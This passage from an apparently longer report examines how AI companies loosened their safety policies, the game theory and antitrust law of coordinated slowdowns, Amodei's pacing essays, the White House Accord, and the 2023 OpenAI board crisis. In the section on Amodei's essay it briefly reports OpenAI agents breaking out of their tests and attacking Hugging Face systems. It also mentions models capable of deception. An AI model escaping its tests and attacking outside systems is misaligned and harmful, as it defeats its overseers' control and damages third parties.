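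Karnofsky is the one clear personal link between the first promises and the retreat from them. He helped frame the idea in 2023, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the work on the third version of its safety policy. His role explains how Anthropic came to revise its policy, but not how loosening spread between companies. Competition and a change of government in Washington affected all of them at once. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone. One could have influenced the other, or both could have reached the same view by looking at the same market.

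Companies also need less help to loosen a safety policy than to adopt one. A board may want to hear from someone it trusts before it accepts an expensive safeguard, but it needs little persuading to save money by loosening one after a rival has publicly done so. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

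Written promises are an imperfect guide to a company's conduct. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but nine months later, on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced the delay in training the company's next model.

### Teaching caution or starting a race

Defenders of this network can cite companies' actions as well as their documents. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards. In May 2025 it switched on the stricter protections its policy required for more dangerous models, including filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since installed similar filters. Because such filters are costly, installing them is better evidence of self-restraint than publishing a policy. However, Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, and the other companies had their own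 reasons to fear a biological attack carried out with their products.

The policies also shaped the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also calls for frameworks. This may be the network's most lasting effect, because laws bind even companies whose leaders have never met Karnofsky or Christiano. Since California now requires these developers to publish a framework, publication there is no longer enough to show self-restraint.

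Some critics think the policies took attention away from a stronger demand, which was to halt AI development. In October 2023, while campaigners were calling for a halt, *RSPs are pauses done right*, by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, argued that the campaigners had no coherent policy and that these conditional pauses were a concrete one. Later that month ARC Evals edited its description of such policies after readers worried that it presented them as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. ARC Evals had never claimed that voluntary promises would be enough. But anyone who gave up campaigning for a pause in 2023 because Anthropic had promised a conditional one had neither the campaign nor the promise by February 2026.

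The more serious charge is that people who feared a race helped to start it. They gave nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI received and most of the first $700 million Anthropic raised, and Tallinn had also invested early in DeepMind. Anthropic's founders say they held back their first chatbot in 2022 to avoid setting off a race. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours of that chatbot were among the reasons OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT. If so, the rivalry that began when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI sped up OpenAI's release even while Anthropic was holding back its own.

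Defenders reply that the race would have happened anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was more than thirty times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. Defenders therefore think it was better to have some cautious people among the leaders than none. This argument is more convincing for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Early money from this circle was only about half a percent of what Anthropic raised before its listing, but it arrived when many venture firms were turning the company down. Without it, the founders might have stayed at other companies, where they would have had less power to hold back a model, but OpenAI would also have had one fewer competitor to race against.

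## Private meetings and talk of a common pace

Leaders of several AI companies have said that the industry is moving too fast and that no company can fix this by slowing down on its own. Many of these leaders have known one another for years, so a private conversation would be an obvious way to find out who would slow down if the others did.

### What a closed meeting can do

A chief executive who admits in public that the company's safeguards are weak may lose customers, alarm investors and give evidence to anyone who wants to sue. In a closed meeting, they can admit it and ask whether the others have solved the problem. The group can also discuss what would count as slowing down and who would check.

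A meeting can also show each company what the other knows. Suppose company A sees an 80 percent chance that company B would slow down if B expected A to do the same, but only an even chance that B has heard of A's willingness. A therefore puts the chance that B slows down at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. If both state their intentions in the same room, A knows that B has heard, and its estimate rises to 80 percent. Game theorists call something "common knowledge" if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

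Like a private meeting, a public speech can create common knowledge, but employees and customers also hear the speech and can complain if the company breaks a promise made in it. Outsiders can't do this when the promise is made privately, as when US steel executives agreed over dinner to keep their prices steady.

### A game between two companies

Suppose A and B must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A, counting both its profits and its risk of harm from an accident. B's position is the same.

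| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that B slows down. A can expect 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p, from racing. Slowing down is better when 4p is more than 2 + p, that is, when p is more than two thirds. At 40 percent A should race, and at 80 percent it should slow down, so the meeting would change its decision.

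If racing alone gave A 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market, racing would be worth 2 + 3p. That is more than the 4p A would expect from slowing down, however likely B is to slow down. Even if talks made A certain that B would slow down, A would still get more from racing (5) than from slowing down (4).

Talk can fail in the first game too. A company that secretly plans to race gets 3 if its rival slows down and 2 if it doesn't, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990. In March 2023, for example, Elon Musk signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause and also started xAI. He may have sincerely wanted a pause, but his signature was poor evidence that his own company would slow down.

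Experiments give more reason to hope that talking helps. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) had people play games in which the choice that was best for both players was also risky. Players reached the best outcome when both could announce their plans beforehand, but often failed to when only one could. In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Sally (1995) reviewed experiments on games in which a player always earns more by cheating, and found that discussion raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. People evidently care about more than their payoffs. But most of the players had little money at stake, and none were acting on behalf of shareholders.

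Adding companies makes agreement harder. If A has four rivals that decide independently, and it gains from slowing down only if all four do, it needs to think each one is more than 90 percent likely to slow down before doing so itself.

### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico and kept journalists out. The guests included Musk, DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Paul Christiano. Participants backed an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and thousands of people later signed it. Musk gave the institute $10 million, which it used to fund 37 research projects that year.

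The letter did not ask anyone to slow down, and the field soon had another competitor. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's lawsuit later made the email public. That summer Musk hosted a meeting of the ethics board that Google had promised DeepMind's founders when it bought their company. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board never met again. By December 2015, Musk, Altman and Sutskever had founded OpenAI.

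The institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, in California, with more than 100 participants. They adopted 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90 percent of participants. One was that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever were among the signatories.

That was an agreement between people at competing companies not to race at the expense of safety, but it set no test, limit or penalty. OpenAI went somewhat further in its charter of April 2018, promising to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Sutskever's presence at Asilomar may have influenced this promise, though OpenAI's founders had worried about a race from the beginning. OpenAI is not known to have acted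 on the promise. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and hurried to release its own chatbot, although the head of DeepMind had signed the principle against cutting corners.

### Group chats and the Bohemian Grove

Much of this contact now takes place on phones. In *The group chats that changed America* (2025), Semafor's Ben Smith described private chats on Signal and WhatsApp that investors, founders and political writers had used since 2020, often with messages set to disappear. Marc Andreessen was among the most active participants. Smith credited the chats with helping form an alliance between part of Silicon Valley and the American right. Two people involved, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, later became White House advisers on AI. The story is about politics in general, though, and describes no agreement between AI companies about safety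 or speed.

In *The Bohemian Grove and Other Retreats* (1974), the sociologist G. William Domhoff studied an older club, based in San Francisco, whose members and guests camp in a redwood forest every summer. By comparing the names of those present with lists of company directors, he found that 40 of the 50 largest US industrial corporations had at least one officer or director at the 1970 camp. Domhoff argued that people who relax together and feel that they belong to an exclusive group come to trust one another, and then agree more easily when they meet in the organisations that shape policy. He did not think that the men ran the country from the camp itself.

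Critics doubt the last step. Robert Dahl had argued in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that researchers can show a group's power only by examining actual decisions in which its wishes conflicted with other people's and prevailed. A guest list doesn't provide that evidence. The most famous event in the club's history is also weak evidence of its influence. In September 1942, scientists and officials planning the atomic bomb met at the Grove because the physicist Ernest Lawrence was a member, but they already belonged to a government committee and would have planned elsewhere if the club had been closed.

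The study of randomly assigned Harvard Business School students is stronger evidence that friendships affect companies than the Puerto Rico meeting or Andreessen's chats. People were not assigned to those at random, and many joined because they already agreed.

### The call to pace the frontier

By July 2026, talk of slowing down had spread well beyond private meetings. Employees of AI companies had started a petition for "pacing" the technology. Altman told reporters at the US Capitol that he wouldn't use the word "deceleration" but that "we've talked about the need to pace it", according to posts collected in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

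On September 12, Dario Amodei published the most detailed public appeal yet, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since the summer. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests and attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He thought earlier proposals for a pause had made little sense because researchers would have learned little from the weak models of the time, but that they could now use an extra year or two to study models capable of real deception.

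He proposed three steps:

- each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress
- governments seek agreement with authoritarian countries, above all China

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altman promised to do the same, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis supported the direction but said the details still needed work. None of these replies included a limit on speed.

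Evaluators could still make a later agreement more likely, because they could check whether a rival was keeping its word. Suppose that in the first game they exposed a racing company early enough for the other to catch up. Slowing down alone might then be worth 1.5 instead of 0, and racing alone 2.5 instead of 3. A would need to think B only 25 percent likely to slow down, rather than 67 percent, before slowing down itself.

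The public replies may have been prompted less by the essay than by earlier private talks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that, before Amodei published the essay, the three companies had been discussing a joint organisation to set standards. OpenAI then said publicly that it was working on safety with its top competitors, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the contacts had gone on for several weeks and needed no antitrust exemption. He compared them to safety cooperation in aviation, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026).

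These are the best-documented talks between AI rivals about safety, but nobody has published minutes, so outsiders know little about their content. A plan for common standards could lead to better tests without delaying any model.

### The lawsuit over the replies

Six days after the essay appeared, four consumers, three of them lawyers, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI business. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. The alleged victims are people who pay for chatbots and might get less for their money, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

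The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' statements as acceptance, and say the companies made their agreement entirely "in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present these statements as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

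The plaintiffs argue that governments, which answer to the public, should make binding safety rules, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026). They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

### How antitrust law treats a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Unlike the ban on shared directors in Section 8 of the Clayton Act, it applies only if the companies have agreed on something. It doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model, even if its rivals then independently decide to do the same. The plaintiffs therefore have to persuade the court that "Dario is right" was a promise and not just an opinion. They also have to show that the agreement harmed them, which is difficult unless it made a product worse or delayed it.

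If the companies did make an agreement, its legality depends partly on what they agreed to do. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. An agreement to use a shared test for dangerous abilities would probably fall under this more lenient rule, but a promise not to release a better model before a certain date looks more like a limit on output.

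Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that it couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. The US government has also sued over an alleged agreement to slow innovation. In 1969 it accused carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled without admitting it.

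### For and against an exemption

Amodei wanted a waiver for certain safety conversations, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had already secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence bill at one stage of negotiations. Congress had not enacted an exemption when the consumers sued.

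One argument for an exemption is that fear of lawsuits can stop companies from sharing useful safety information. The lawsuit makes this more plausible because the plaintiffs cited a public request for legal permission as evidence of guilt.

An exemption could also let companies sign a contract that courts would enforce. In the game where a company gets 5 for racing alone, talk is useless. But a contract that fined a company 2 for racing while its rival slowed down would reduce that payoff to 3. Slowing down would then be the better choice whenever the rival was more than two-thirds likely to slow down too.

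Opponents of an exemption argue that companies could use safety as cover for a cartel. According to the title of the Law360 article, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and a leader gains from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position.

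That motive is a reason for someone other than the companies to set the limit, but it doesn't make the danger less real.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome government guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if officials started trading off competition against safety, they would soon be asked to do the same for other political goals. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

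The experts are probably right about shared tests, incident reports and research, where a letter may be enough. A limit on the pace of development is different because it would reduce competition on purpose. It would be legally safer for the companies to lobby for a law that imposes the limit, since antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang met President Trump at the White House, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Their six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls,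 audits and board oversight.

The meeting brought more rivals together than the private talks about a standards body, and everyone could see who had signed. But none of the Accord's three commitments limits speed, and Trump also backed more data centres that day. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On December 3, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors might make a later agreement on pace easier to check.

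Google, OpenAI and Anthropic meanwhile continued with their own plan for a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Two proposals on November 30

On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published a plan for limiting progress. Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

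Their suggested measure was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Rivals could compare this number more easily than a general promise to be careful. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit while improving its model through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and can add abilities without improving text prediction. Kaplan still offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

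In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for laws that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and limit the pace of development. One proposed rule would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly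 too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

The forecasters expect more from waiting periods, if companies keep to them throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
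|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and the second row assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They still suggest that the act that got the most attention may have had the least effect on the pace. Competitors can also infer less about a company's intentions from a small sacrifice, since even a company that planned to race could make one. No rival is known to have matched the delay by December 5.

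Amodei also suggests that one company's restraint could spread through hiring. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to fit in. He also argues that Anthropic's success pushes its rivals both to copy its safeguards and to build powerful AI faster.

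Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the danger, and that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and wants a pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American, so even if they kept to a common pace, the Chinese developers that both men worry about would not have to.

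## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the legal power to do so, and no investor had a vote. Within five days Altman had his job back and three of the four directors had lost their seats. The episode is the best available test of which ties matter when a board uses its formal power.

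The crisis is also unusually well documented, because Elon Musk's lawsuit made many private messages public and most of the main figures testified under oath. But Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his claims, and GeekWire, which read more than 200 of the exhibits, calls them a partial record.

### A board with three empty seats

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three of them left by the summer. Reid Hoffman resigned in March, citing possible conflicts with his investments in AI start-ups. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink who has four children with him, left the same month, as Musk was starting xAI. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president. In November, The New York Times reported that the remaining six had failed to agree on replacements.

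| Director | Outside ties | Voted to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investor in many start-ups, including the nuclear energy company Helion, a possible supplier to OpenAI | No |
| Greg Brockman | Investor in Helion | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | None known outside OpenAI, where he was chief scientist | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, which offered chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals | Yes |
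| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University who had worked at Open Philanthropy | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur active in effective altruism | Yes |

The vacancies made the dismissal possible by shrinking the board from nine members to six, which lowered the majority from five votes to four. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony of October 2025, but thought it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Hoffman had been Microsoft's only link to the board, so his departure over a conflict of interest helped make possible a decision that surprised Microsoft.

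The directors' outside ties are a poor explanation for the vote to remove Altman. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. A few weeks later he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

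### The evidence against Altman

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, most likely at D'Angelo's request. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to those three, because he believed if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear."

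Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also repeated her account of her conversations with other people, and testified that it hadn't occurred to him to check with them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and that the board dismissed Altman over a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Altman's side describes ChatGPT as a research preview built on existing technology, and he said the board had talked about a chat product for months. He admitted that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. He testified about "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board"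 (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

### Friday to Sunday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and told Murati that evening that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she phoned Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. At noon in California the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no example. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted that by that evening The Information had reported the departure of three researchers, including Jakub Pachocki.

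On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By 8:25 that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then use the subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him.

Other investors had less to offer, and Reuters reported on Monday that some were exploring a lawsuit against the directors. The case would have been hard to win because OpenAI had warned investors to treat their money as something like a donation, and the directors' legal duty was to the charity's purpose.

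Murati spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, in her place. Late that night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman, and promised in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) to remain OpenAI's partner. He later testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been OpenAI's staff joining a competitor.

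### The employees' letter and the share sale

Within days, more than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Sutskever also signed, three days after he had helped dismiss Altman. He testified that he had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way".

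Employees had a financial reason to feel strongly about the dismissal. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) cites reporting that, after the dismissal, investors were pulling out of such sales and considering whether to value OpenAI's shares at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter describes this as an increase of nearly 300 percent, but it is about 176 percent. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier price could sell them for about $2.8 million if the sale went ahead.

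Signing the letter also carried little risk. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the staff would cost about $25 billion, or roughly $32 million per employee, which was enough to match their pay and the shares they had been promised. A threat to resign is usually hard to believe because people need their salaries, but these employees could move to Microsoft without losing theirs.

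Nobody surveyed the signatories, so it isn't clear how many signed for the money. Some were loyal to Altman, and others may have signed because nearly everyone around them had. In the letter, they complained about how the board had acted. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)).

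At a meeting after Altman's dismissal, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without him and that this would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think OpenAI was in them.

### The call with Anthropic

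That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on Saturday or Sunday, and that a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei followed. The Amodeis were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

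Sutskever didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. The Information reported at the time that the board had approached Dario Amodei and he had declined. Sutskever also didn't know what the obstacles were. Two likely ones were that Anthropic's backers Amazon and Google competed with Microsoft, and that Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI had given it a say over mergers.

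OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the ties linking Toner to Daniela Amodei through Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky. Those ties may explain how the two sides could arrange a call so quickly, though no deal followed. The ties don't show that the directors dismissed Altman for Anthropic's benefit. A board that urgently needed a chief executive would have had reason to call Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former head of research, even without them.

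### Choosing directors by text message

While negotiating his return on Tuesday, November 21, Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Smith by text about who should sit on the new board. Musk's lawyers introduced the thread at trial in May 2026 with most of the names visible. GeekWire reports that Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Scott had suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella admitted under oath that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

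Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Smith thought Summers was "too risky", but Altman asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with him, and Summers joined. Of the dozen or so people the executives suggested or praised that day, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, later became a director. Nadella testified that the board was free to ignore his advice and that Altman had started the discussion.

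Altman's return became public that night. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman didn't regain his board seat at first and accepted an internal investigation.

### The outside review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The firm concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because their relationship with him had broken down and they no longer trusted him, not because they were concerned about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct didn't require it. It also found that the board had acted in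 a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

Testimony supports much of this. Murati described her complaints as "completely management related", and she wanted Altman to stay. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

The review doesn't account so well for the distrust that concerned safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that this wasn't true (Dupré, 2026, in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Sutskever's memo included an episode about GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board, although he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board. To oversee safety, directors must be able to trust what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews, even if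 every model so far has been harmless.

Outsiders also can't check the review, because OpenAI never published the full report. Zilis testified that this secrecy worried her more than anything else about the affair. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and Altman had proposed both of them for the board. That doesn't prove bias, since Smith objected to Summers because Altman's future would depend on him, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

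### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a broader explanation. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers a higher price for a clean company because it can make more money by polluting. A shareholder with few votes can't change the outcome and doesn't feel responsible for it, so even one who dislikes pollution accepts the offer. The directors expect such a bid, so they start polluting first to keep control.

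OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by limiting shareholders' power. But they also paid employees and cloud companies partly in shares or rights to future profit. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit, as shareholders do, and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power. On this reading, OpenAI's board had protected itself against investors in general but not against Microsoft and the company's staff.

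OpenAI was under pressure to raise revenue before the crisis. Murati testified that Altman told her in 2022 that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. Microsoft was then considering investing up to $10 billion more.

The chapter describes its account of the crisis as speculation, and several facts fit it badly. Sutskever owned shares in OpenAI, but he voted for the dismissal and testified that he wasn't concerned about losing them. If WilmerHale was right about the board's motives, the dismissal wasn't a safety decision, so the profit motive didn't override one. No director is known to have asked for a model to be delayed that week. In May 2025, after discussions with two state attorneys general, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, so outsiders can also stop drift.

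One option discussed in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. These awards usually last about three years, but some dangers might not appear for decades, and someone would have to measure safety fairly. The company could instead pay staff in cash and borrow on terms that become more expensive if it abandons its mission. But it would be hard to find enough lenders willing to accept lower returns for the sake of that mission.

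### A board that didn't explain itself

Others blame the directors for preparing poorly and not explaining the dismissal. Nadella called it "amateur city" and testified that he couldn't get clear reasons from the board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen, threatened to resign unless it gave him evidence of wrongdoing (*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*). The directors had given Murati less than a day to prepare and, as far as is known, had no plan for winning over the staff.

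They had apparently expected Murati to do it. Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and wouldn't tell her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Keeping the discussions secret beforehand also had a purpose, if Sutskever was right that Altman would have stopped them.

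Better explanations might have changed some minds, but Murati's conduct gives reason to doubt it. She had supplied much of the evidence and texted Altman that weekend that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", yet she still wanted him back. A fuller public statement also wouldn't have rescued the share sale or made Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI's researchers.

### What a single case can show

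Investors got the chief executive they wanted, but the crisis doesn't show that they always will. Microsoft and nearly all the employees wanted Altman back, so nobody can tell which of them the board gave way to. The employees' threat to quit was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire them, and the offer was worth making because hundreds of them might leave. Nadella would have had far less to bargain with if the staff had been as indifferent as Sutskever expected, and Microsoft might have accepted the dismissal if the staff had supported it.

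Other conditions were unusual too. A large share sale was pending, AI researchers could find new jobs immediately, and the board had only four members left after it removed Altman and Brockman. The case is also famous because the board failed. When directors persuade a chief executive to change course or leave quietly, outsiders may never learn of the conflict.

Shared directors mattered little during the five days of the crisis. Financial and employment ties had more influence than the directors' legal authority, at least when the directors had few allies inside the company.

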